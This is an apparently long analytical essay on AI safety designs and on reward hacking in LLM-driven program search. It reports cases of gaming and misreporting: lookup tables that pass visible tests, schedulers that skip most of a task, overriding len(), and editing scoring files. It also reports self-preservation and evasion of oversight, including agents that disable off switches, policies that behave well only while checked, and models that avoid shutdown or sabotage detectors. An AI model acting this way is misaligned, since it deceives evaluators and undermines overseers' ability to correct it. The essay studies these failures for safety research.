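*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose uncertainty about new situations serves as a safeguard. The agent normally maximizes expected reward, but it hands control to a trusted *mentor*, such as a human operator, when the future looks too uncertain. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, trying something new can improve them only slightly but, according to its model, could lead to a very large loss.

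At each step, unless a mentor is already in the middle of a longer turn, the agent does the following:

1. Calculate the highest expected future reward, as a discounted average per step. If this is −1 or lower, let a mentor take the step.
2. Otherwise, with a probability of t^(−1/3) at step t, give a randomly chosen mentor a longer turn, so that the agent can learn from it.
3. In all other cases, take the action with the highest expected reward.

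If the agent assigns probability p to every reward being −L from now on, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)·p. A mentor therefore takes over once p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% for L = 999.

The capability theorem states that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows slightly faster than T^(2/3), so their share tends to zero. This can take a very long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the theorem gives mentors control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% of the time around the trillionth.

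The safety theorem implies that the agent's own maximizing never causes an event E before a mentor has caused it, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C).

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is a constant. The reasoning resembles that of Cohen and colleagues, but here it favors caution. If E is simple, the hypothesis that all rewards will be −L once E has happened is also simple, and nothing the agent has seen can refute it. Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the required L. A larger L also makes the agent call its mentors more often, so an agent protected against complicated disasters may do little by itself.

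Both theorems assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers and that its rewards are never negative. The safety result also requires that the mentors never cause the disaster themselves, even when they take over partway through something the agent began. The agent considers all computable environments, so no computer can run it exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it can't be the first to reach an achievement that is simple to describe and beyond all the mentors.

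### Choosing the distribution and q

Quantilizers don't require anyone to write down everything people value, but they do need a distribution that is safe on average. Human demonstrations are one source, though Carey's largest set had only 3,835. A model of human behavior can supply unlimited samples, but it may assign some probability to things no human would do. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build, and a Forethought author says that how to train one is an open problem.

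If the average harm under the trusted distribution D is c and the designers accept an expected harm of r, they can set q = c/r. But c is hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 actions from D is a disaster, a team would have to check about 30,000 of them and find no disasters.

Designers also face a constant temptation to lower q. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant warn that lowering it will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A team that sees only the proxy score could not tell where to stop. If good solutions are rarer than disasters under the trusted distribution, no value of q makes good solutions likely while keeping the limit on the probability of disaster low.

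### Successors

A satisficer might build a maximizer as an easy way to reach its goal. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely to, because delegating to a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the trusted distribution gives building a maximizer a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing it in each decision.

That argument is weaker when the trusted distribution describes the work of machine learning engineers. They routinely write programs that maximize something, so the bound does little to prevent the quantilizer from writing one. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Even a successor that is also a quantilizer may weaken the guarantee. If it uses the first agent's choices as its trusted distribution, two agents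 with q = 1% can together make an action 10,000 times as likely as it was under the original distribution. Golden Handcuffs does not solve this problem either. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent might create a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

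## When the score itself is wrong: results from program search

Program search lacks the protection of a trusted distribution because it keeps editing the programs that have scored best so far. Several 2026 studies measured what happens in these searches when the score is flawed.

### Language models as proposers

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, replaced the random mutations of older evolutionary search with a language model that writes new versions of a function. It beat the best known results on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line.

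AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method from single functions to entire codebases and improved matrix multiplication algorithms that had stood for more than 50 years. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) explains that such systems store programs with their scores and usually pick a high-scoring one as the parent of each new program. Many systems keep several separate populations, called islands, and occasionally copy the best programs between them, so that an early success does not immediately take over the whole search.

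The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this kind of search to a coding agent's own code. It tests each new version on coding problems, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as rewriting the agent's code as one block and improving a single score.

### SpecBench: visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often programs that pass their tests fail to work as a whole. It has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which check one feature at a time. An average of 93 held-out tests check whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining tables and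 grouping rows, while a held-out test may need both in one query. The specification covers everything in the held-out tests, and a reference program passes all of them. The *gap* is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of held-out tests passed.

The researchers combined three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) with three search strategies:

- *Linear* improves one program step by step and returns the last version, whatever its score.
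- *Autoresearch*, based on Karpathy's loop, also works along a single line but keeps the version with the highest visible score.
- *AIDE* builds a tree of programs. At each step it picks the most promising one and has the agent improve or debug it.

Three of the four researchers also helped write the paper that introduced AIDE, so they were comparing their own method with two others.

Most combinations passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out ones. Claude Code's gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. With Codex, Autoresearch had the largest gap and AIDE the highest held-out score. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap.

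The keep-the-best rule can't be the main cause of these gaps, because Claude Code did about as badly under Linear, which doesn't use the rule. The coding agents run the visible tests while they work, so they optimize for those tests no matter which version the outer search keeps.

During the search, the typical gap stayed fairly flat under Autoresearch but rose in the later steps under AIDE and Linear. One likely reason it stayed flat is that the visible scores were already close to the maximum. Once the incumbent passes every visible test, no candidate can beat it, so the search keeps it and the gap can't grow. But the search also can't replace a brittle program with a sound one that passes the same tests. The gap can also be large even when it stays flat, as the Codex result shows.

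In one case, selection clearly did harm. Codex, running under AIDE, had to write a C compiler. It first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE selected the lookup table because it compared only scores on the visible tests.

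Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent had built parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, but much of what they measured is unfinished work that the visible tests did not catch. This would explain why stronger models had smaller gaps and why larger tasks had larger ones. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

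An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, looked at longer searches. Agents had to speed up small GPU programs called kernels, and the true objective was faster training of a whole model. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel became faster but training did not. The gap between the share of tasks where the kernel became faster and the share where training did grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Not all of these cases are exploits, because doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 1% of the training time saves only half a percent, which measurement noise can easily hide.

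### Three transactions out of 300

The clearest example of an exploit taking over a search comes from Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They studied three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 programs for each pair of method and task. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task from the same language model, prompted with only the task description.

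In the transaction task, a program has to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The researchers then ran the programs again and gave credit only to those that scheduled every transaction. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs had scheduled every transaction.

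Three of the five scoring programs accepted work that skipped most of the task:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast (sending data between clouds) | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that understated its own cost | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM (running a language-model service) | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
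| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Even a rare exploit can decide the final result, because teams usually report the best of many runs. Only one in 40 transaction runs ended with the exploit. If each run has an independent 1-in-40 chance of finding it, the best of 40 runs will use the exploit 64% of the time.

The language model also affects whether a search finds an exploit. Oved and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for their main experiments. When they repeated the transaction task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction.

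### How an exploit spreads

In the worst transaction run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the score that exploit produces. A search that favors high-scoring parents will tend to produce this result once one exploit appears.

Suppose an archive holds 40 programs and the search picks 70% of parents from the top fifth (eight programs), as OpenEvolve does by default. A new exploit with the highest score is the parent of 8.75% of new programs. If its descendants keep the exploit, they also enter the top eight and become parents. After about 30 new programs on average, the exploit and its descendants fill all eight places and supply at least 70% of the parents. In a loop with a single incumbent, the exploit becomes the only parent immediately.

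Exploits can also spread through the language model's prompts. Ishibashi and colleagues note that OpenEvolve's prompts include the three highest-scoring programs, so the model may copy an exploit from them even when the parent program has none. Dividing the programs into islands only slows the spread. If five islands form a ring and each copies its best programs to its neighbors after every 50 new programs, an exploit can reach all five after two rounds of copying.

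Finding 69 different programs with the same high score is no stronger evidence that the score is right than finding one, because the programs share an ancestor.

### Scores that only go up

*EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) describes a search that writes programs and always keeps the ten highest-scoring ones. The best recorded score therefore can't fall, but Farmer points out that this guarantee doesn't cover new test episodes. Farmer ran ten searches on each of six simulated control tasks. Each search scored its programs on ten fixed episodes, and Farmer later tested the winners on 100 new ones.

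In four tasks, all ten searches ended with a program that did better on the new episodes than the one they had after the first generation. In Acrobot, where a program has to swing up a two-part pendulum, six of the ten ended with a worse one, though the decline was not statistically significant. The new episodes used the same measure of success, so the likely cause is overfitting to the ten search episodes rather than an error in what the score measures.

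Yu and colleagues had a more serious failure. They evolved a coding agent's *harness*, the software around the language model, including its prompts, tools and control code. The agent had to write code that worked and resisted a known attack. One version of the search showed the proposer the raw error messages from the tests and accepted any new harness that passed at least as many functional tests as before. This version scored 100% on function, on security and on both combined across 30 tasks, up from a combined score of 46.7% with the original harness. When the researchers inspected the agent's code, they found it wasn't secure. They give no held-out score for this version, so the size of the error is unknown.

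The same study found a milder form of the problem in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Several of its agents relied on built-in assumptions about the search tasks, such as that every bug was a certain kind of memory error. Its security score rose by 20 points on the search tasks but not at all on held-out tasks with unfamiliar types of crash. Yu and colleagues' own method gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 on the unfamiliar ones, so almost half of its apparent improvement did not carry over. Each set had 30 tasks, so one task is worth 3.3 points.

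In a separate test, the researchers removed the protection around the scoring files. The agent went directly to the file that computed the score, and the run then reported 100% on everything. Normally, the researchers run each evaluation in an isolated container and restore the scoring files after every edit. All these protections were in place when the earlier search reached 100% with insecure code.

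*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiences among 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. Exploits were frequent, and one participant said that runs which seemed to be going well had often been cheating. In one case, a program created its own type of list and redefined its length.

AlphaEvolve can't modify the function that computes the score, but this did not prevent the trick. In Python, calling `len()` on an object runs the object's own code, so if the tested program made the object, the scorer is running the program's code. A scorer can avoid this particular problem by running the program separately and accepting only plain numbers or text from it.

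### Reviewing candidates before they become parents

A second agent can read each program in a search and exclude exploits before they produce descendants. Ishibashi and colleagues built this into a system called Vesper and tested it on the problem of placing 26 circles in a square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sums are about 2.636, but searches with GPT-5.2-Codex and no reviewer recorded scores above 10 billion.

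The reviewer flagged 7.8% of programs from GPT-5.2-Codex in one setting and 16.6% in another, but none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The researchers conclude that stronger models produce more exploits. SpecBench's results are compatible with this conclusion because most of its gaps came from unfinished programs, which stronger models produce less often. A stronger model can be better at both building a program and finding a flaw in the score. But two models on one task are weak evidence for a general trend, and the researchers don't report how often the reviewer was wrong.

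Ishibashi and colleagues also write that reviewing improved the stronger model's results, but their table does not support this. Without a reviewer, the best valid score was 2.63599 in both settings. With a reviewer, it was 2.63599 in one setting and 2.63110 in the other. The weaker model had no exploits to remove, and its scores were lower with a reviewer, probably because reviewing used part of the budget. There were only two runs per setting. The searches without a reviewer still found excellent valid solutions alongside the exploits, and the researchers could pick them out by discarding every score above 3. They could not use that filter on a problem where nobody knows what a plausible score is.

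In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, the agent occasionally reviewed its search and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. On the GPU kernels, reviewing after 15% of steps cut the share of cases with proxy gains but no real gains from 78.5% to 61.5%, and reviewing after each clear improvement in the score cut it to 59.1%. Reviewing after 10% or 20% of steps didn't help, so the good result at 15% looks partly like luck. On a second benchmark, reviewing after each clear improvement raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

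AlphaEvolve has a reviewer that checks the setup of an experiment before it starts. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, the reviewer was good at spotting common loopholes, but new exploits still appeared during the search. They give no detection rates.

A reviewer has to catch every exploit, because one miss is enough for the search to fail. In Vesper's worst setting, the reviewer flagged an average of 92 programs per run. If a search produces 92 exploits and the reviewer independently misses 5% of them, at least one will get through 99% of the time. That exploit can then become a parent, and its descendants will tend to inherit the feature that fooled the reviewer. Reviewing therefore only delays the failure, unless the reviewer is almost perfect or exploits are very rare.

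### Checking the output

Validity checks have the best record of the remedies tested so far. The scorers for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem check every solution themselves, and Oved and colleagues found no exploits among the 240 winning programs on these tasks. On PRISM, requiring a minimum success rate excluded the invalid winners of 22 runs. Checks work well on the two geometry tasks because the requirements are short and complete: circles must not overlap, and points must lie inside the triangle.

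Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Let the Barbarians In* that research on computer systems suits this kind of search because correctness is easy to check. For example, counting tasks shows whether a load balancer has scheduled them all. The transaction task comes from the same group's collection of problems, but its scorer lacked such a check and accepted a schedule with 3 of 300 transactions.

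There is no sign that requiring valid programs makes a search much worse. Cheng and colleagues compared OpenEvolve, which has no such requirement, with ShinkaEvolve, which uses only correct programs as parents. In 20 comparisons that also included a third system, OpenEvolve had the best result in nine and ShinkaEvolve in eight. The systems differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough indication.

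On Cloudcast, checking that all the data arrived did not catch programs that understated their costs. These programs supplied their own version of the network's prices, which the scorer then used. Rerunning them gave the same false cost, so the researchers caught them only by comparing the network each program submitted with the real one. Removing these programs lowered EvoX's advantage from 1.08 to 1.05.

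Auditing the results after a search doesn't require rerunning every program. Oved and colleagues reran a program only if it would have become the new best, which took about six reruns per run instead of 200. They recommend recording, during the search, how much of the task each program completes, so that no reruns are necessary.

Held-out tests reveal an exploit only if they check something the exploit gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues show this with a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed all of its developers' tests on a standard collection of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that gives three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard collection tests only whether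 valid programs run correctly, so holding back some of its programs for an audit would not have revealed the problem.

Moving harder tests into the visible set had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9. It grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points, so its improvement may come from just a few tests.

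### Returning to independent samples

A search could also stop building on earlier winners, which would restore the bound for best-of-n sampling. The main result of Oved and colleagues suggests that this sometimes lowers the best score only slightly. Each evolved program uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because its prompt contains earlier programs. When evolution and independent sampling had the same number of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. On the Heilbronn problem, where small improvements keep adding up, it was 23% to 28% higher.

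The loss in score depends on the language model as well as the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution scored 30% higher on average across the three systems tasks. Drawing six times as many samples also makes the bound six times looser.

The unaudited scores suggest that none of the 8,000 independent transaction programs used the 3-of-300 exploit. This is weak evidence that independent sampling is safer, because evolution found the exploit in only three of 120 runs, or about once per 8,000 programs. At that rate, 8,000 independent samples would miss it 37% of the time by chance.

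### Smaller edits

Yu and colleagues compared rewriting the whole harness with editing one kind of component at a time. Their system decides which part needs to change, such as the tools or the control code, and reverts any edit outside the files for that part, but it doesn't limit the size of an edit. On 60 held-out tasks, the original harness solved 43.3%, the harness from whole rewrites solved 35.0%, and the harness from restricted edits solved 58.3%.

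The restriction may not account for the whole 23-point difference. The same scores appear elsewhere in the paper as a comparison between harnesses evolved without and with feedback from running the code. If the two searches also differed in their feedback, the scores can't show how much of the difference came from the narrower edits.

A strict limit on the size of each change would not block short exploits, such as redefining the length of a list, and it could even favor some long ones. SpecBench's C compiler task has 46 visible tests, and a lookup table can grow by one answer at a time. Each new answer passes another test, so a keep-the-best search would accept every step, just as it accepts each correct bit on OneMax, and the table could be complete after 46 small changes. A genuine compiler needs code to read a program, analyze its structure and generate instructions before it passes its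 first test, so a rule that accepts only improvements would reject the early edits toward it.

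## Resources, shutdown and correction: the incentives that remain

The exploits that appeared in program search raised a score without giving the program any control over the people running it. An agent that acts in the world has other ways to score well, such as gathering resources or preventing people from switching it off. The usual argument for expecting this behavior is about maximizers, but much of that argument also applies to agents that don't maximize.

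### Two doors

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies decision rules that people can redirect by changing a setting, usually the utility function. In the paper, a rule is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favors the first set, rearranging the utilities can make it favor the second.

Suppose door A leads to one outcome and door B to three. Utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. A maximizer chooses door A in the 6 assignments where the outcome behind it is worth 10, and door B in the other 18.

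The proof starts with an assignment where the maximizer chooses A. Swapping the utility of A's outcome with that of one of B's outcomes makes the maximizer choose B. There are three such swaps, and each leads to a different assignment, because the new position of the 10 shows which swap to undo. So at least three times as many assignments favor B as favor A. In general, if B contains n copies of A's set of outcomes, at least n times as many rearrangements favor B as favor A.

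This argument doesn't require the agent to pick the best outcome. The table counts how many of the 24 assignments make each door more likely under different rules. The satisficer is the threshold agent described earlier, which chooses at random among acceptable outcomes.

| Rule | A more likely | B more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Minimizer, which picks the lowest utility | 6 | 18 | 0 |
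| Satisficer with a level of 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Quantilizer with q = 50% and a uniform distribution | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Best of two random draws | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Averaged over all 24 assignments, each of these rules chooses door A exactly 25% of the time. The rules depend only on utilities, and each outcome has each utility equally often, so no outcome has an advantage, even when the rule settles for good enough.

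Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilizers only when the starting distribution is uniform, but a designer would not use a uniform one. Suppose a trusted distribution gives A's outcome a probability of 97% and each of B's three outcomes 1%. A quantilizer with q = 50% can at most double the probability of each outcome, so it chooses door B at most 6% of the time under any of the 24 assignments. A good trusted distribution can therefore prevent the tendency, because it makes some outcomes more likely regardless of their utility.

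A keep-the-best search falls between these cases because it favors its starting point, but less so the longer it runs. Suppose it starts with A's outcome and tries the three outcomes behind door B one at a time. On average, A's outcome is still the best found so far in half of all assignments after one trial, a third after two, and a quarter after all three, which is the same share as for a maximizer.

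### Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theorem with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer goes right in four of them, and a minimizer also goes right in four. A satisficer that accepts any utility of at least 3 always goes right in two assignments and goes right half the time in the other four, so it is never more likely to go left than right. The agent tends to survive even without a wish to, because survival is the only way to reach most of the outcomes.

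The result is about choosing outcomes, not individual actions. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random and steers toward it survives two-thirds of the time, but one that presses buttons at random may soon run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination versus turning the steering wheel at random.

An agent's skill therefore matters too. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions over final screens would lead a maximizer to leave. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items such as keys and swords can't redirect it. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for such games, probably can be redirected. Turner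 and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, in which case the harmlessness of weak systems is only temporary.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem counts rearrangements of utilities but does not measure how likely training is to produce any of them. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not proved that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. Their result is no cause for concern if the system shares human interests, and it does not apply if the decision rule is not retargetable. They also could not yet extend it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

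In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises three objections to an earlier theorem by Turner and others about optimal policies. He expects many of his points to carry over to the theorem's extensions. The first objection is that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most people don't rob banks, because they also care about other things. The theorem defines power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent whose goal is to save the whales could also seek power in this sense.

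Thorstad's second objection is that designers can change the number of outcomes. Suppose door A leads to shutdown and door B leads to three outcomes. If the designers replace shutdown with ten harmless outcomes, such as counting sheep in ten different ways, a maximizer chooses A under 10 out of 13 assignments on average. Either this trick works and the danger is easy to fix, or a sophisticated agent would value all ten outcomes about equally, in which case counting outcomes was never a good way to predict what it would do.

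The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2, it will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would lead it to do something else. Any conclusion about real systems therefore requires showing that training could easily have produced the rearranged values instead. This seems to me the most serious gap, since designers choose reward functions for a purpose and training does not shuffle them.

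Turner's view of these results has changed. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) concluded from the theorems that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, and estimated about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. Two years later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner called both power-seeking papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted spending thousands of hours on such theorems. Turner still listed serious dangers in the essay, including people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects. In the comments, Turner agreed that training a powerful system for a very long time on the results of its actions could be a very bad idea.

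The theorem therefore shows that avoiding maximization isn't enough to make an agent safe, but it doesn't establish that any particular training process will produce an agent that seeks power.

### A search can retain a planner

A keep-the-best rule selects policies by their results, so it will retain a policy that plans if planning scores better. Suppose a loop writes programs to solve mazes. A program that stores 50 routes can get full marks if the test always uses the same 50 mazes. But if every round uses new mazes, only a program that searches for a route will keep scoring well, so the loop will end up with a planner even though nobody specified that the program should plan.

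Evan Hubinger and colleagues analyzed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called a learned system a *mesa-optimizer* if it itself searches for options that do well on some internal objective. They argued that training is more likely to produce one if the tasks vary widely, because a general search procedure can handle situations that never came up in training and can be simpler than a long list of specific responses.

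The internal objective may differ from the one the designers used for training. If every exit in the training mazes is green, a policy that looks for exits and a policy that looks for green objects get the same score. The difference shows only when a maze has a green object somewhere else.

Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about a policy that scores well in order to avoid modification. They gave three conditions for this: the policy's objective must extend beyond the current round of training, the policy must understand that training selects or changes it according to its behavior, and it must expect this pressure to end at some point. Such a policy would behave as its designers want until then, so a keep-the-best rule could not distinguish it from a policy with the intended goal.

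Critics doubt that ordinary training leads systems to deceive their trainers. One common argument that it will is that many goals would motivate such deception, while only a few goals are the intended ones. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalize. Almost none of the functions that fit a set of addition problems get even half of the other problems right, yet networks trained on four-digit addition learn to add.

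According to Turner, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is not a valid argument, but said his own arguments were about the number of parameter settings or about a preference for simple programs. Turner replied that nobody understands the parameter settings of neural networks well enough to make the first argument, and that the second has little to do with neural networks.

This dispute is about whether deception would arise without anyone training for it. The claim that a search can retain a planner is much weaker and easier to confirm. Both coding agents in the Quran experiment arrived at programs that search for the best alignment because those programs scored well.

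Turner also argues that a network trained by reinforcement learning need not try to get reward, because methods such as PPO use the reward only to set how strongly each example changes the network. A keep-the-best rule selects for high scores more directly, since it compares whole policies. But the policy it keeps still need not have the score as its goal, since a lookup table can score highest without having any goal.

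### An incentive that selection brought out

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that selecting among learners can produce behavior that the learners' own training discourages. They call an incentive *hidden* if some behavior would raise a learner's performance but the learner acts as if it would not.

In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In each round it can cooperate or defect, and its reward is calculated as follows:

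- It starts from −0.5.
- It gains 1 point if it cooperated in the previous round.
- It loses 0.5 points if it cooperates now.

Defecting always earns 0.5 points more in the current round, but cooperating adds one point in the next. The researchers trained the agents to consider only the current reward, so the agents should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training they nearly always did.

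The researchers then added population-based training, which closely resembles the keep-the-best rule. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

An agent that cooperates with probability p earns an average of (p − 1)/2 points per round, so one that cooperates 90% of the time earns −0.05 and one that cooperates 10% of the time earns −0.45. The selection step compares only these results, so it copies the first agent, even though each agent's own training pushes it toward defecting.

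Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it represents any action that changes an agent's future circumstances in its favor. In a simulated news service, learners had to predict which articles users would click. Population-based training made them accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users shift more quickly. This extra drift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%. In the simulation, recommendations influence users by design, so the results are evidence about the effect of selection, not about how easily real users change.

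Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation.

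Such behavior can also arise without selection between learners. In three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent seldom changed its move, so its cooperative moves usually followed other cooperative moves and appeared to bring more reward than they actually did.

### After a model learns to exploit its score

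Two studies from 2025 suggest that learning exploits can change a language model's behavior beyond the tasks where it learned them. For *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of harmless exploits in small tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then exploited scores in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave dangerous advice and tried to avoid shutdown, although the examples included neither.

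Anthropic researchers found a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about possible exploits, then trained it on real coding tasks where those exploits worked. Once the model had learned to use them, it also reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect exploits. Telling the model during training that exploits were acceptable largely prevented these wider effects, even though the model kept using the exploits.

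Both teams deliberately made it easy for the models to learn exploits, so the results don't show how often models learn them by accident. If a loop only stores programs, deleting a program also removes its exploit, but the results suggest that a model trained on winning solutions may keep using such exploits after the team deletes the program.

An incentive can also have no effect for a long time. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined whether language models give up a familiar action when it stops working. Reinforcement learning made them switch more often where switching helped and less often where it did not. But when switching was rare in the models' initial training data, they did not discover it during reinforcement learning, and it became rarer still. Similarly, a team may have seen no exploits only because its proposer has not tried any yet.

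### When a supervisor overrides the agent

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what agents learn if a supervisor sometimes replaces their actions. The answer depends on how the algorithm judges an action:

- *Q-learning* assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action at the next step, even if the supervisor actually prevents this.
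- *Virtual Sarsa* assumes that the agent will take whatever action its current policy chooses next.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the agent really carried out next, including any change by the supervisor.
- *Evolution strategies* ignore individual steps and compare policies by their total reward.

In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 point in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3 points.

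The table shows what the algorithms learned in all 100 training runs, with the average reward that follows from these rules. The last row shows an honest policy for comparison.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
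| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well during the check and uses the exploit afterward. The search tried different policies and this one had the highest reward, so the agent did not need to understand supervision or intend to deceive anyone. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

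The algorithms also differed in a small grid world where a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. Evolution strategies and Empirical Sarsa learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left it alone. But ignoring changes to its actions can also make an agent perform worse. In another grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two learned not to.

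Langlois and Everitt point out that genetic algorithms and all other methods that evaluate a policy only by its total reward have the same objective as evolution strategies. A keep-the-best loop that scores policies under supervision is one of these methods. Starting from the honest policy with 1.8 points, it would accept the deceptive one with 2.7 as soon as the proposer found it. A team that tried all four algorithms and kept the policy with the highest reward would make the same choice. Q-learning's indifference to the off switch is therefore useful only if no outer loop selects against it.

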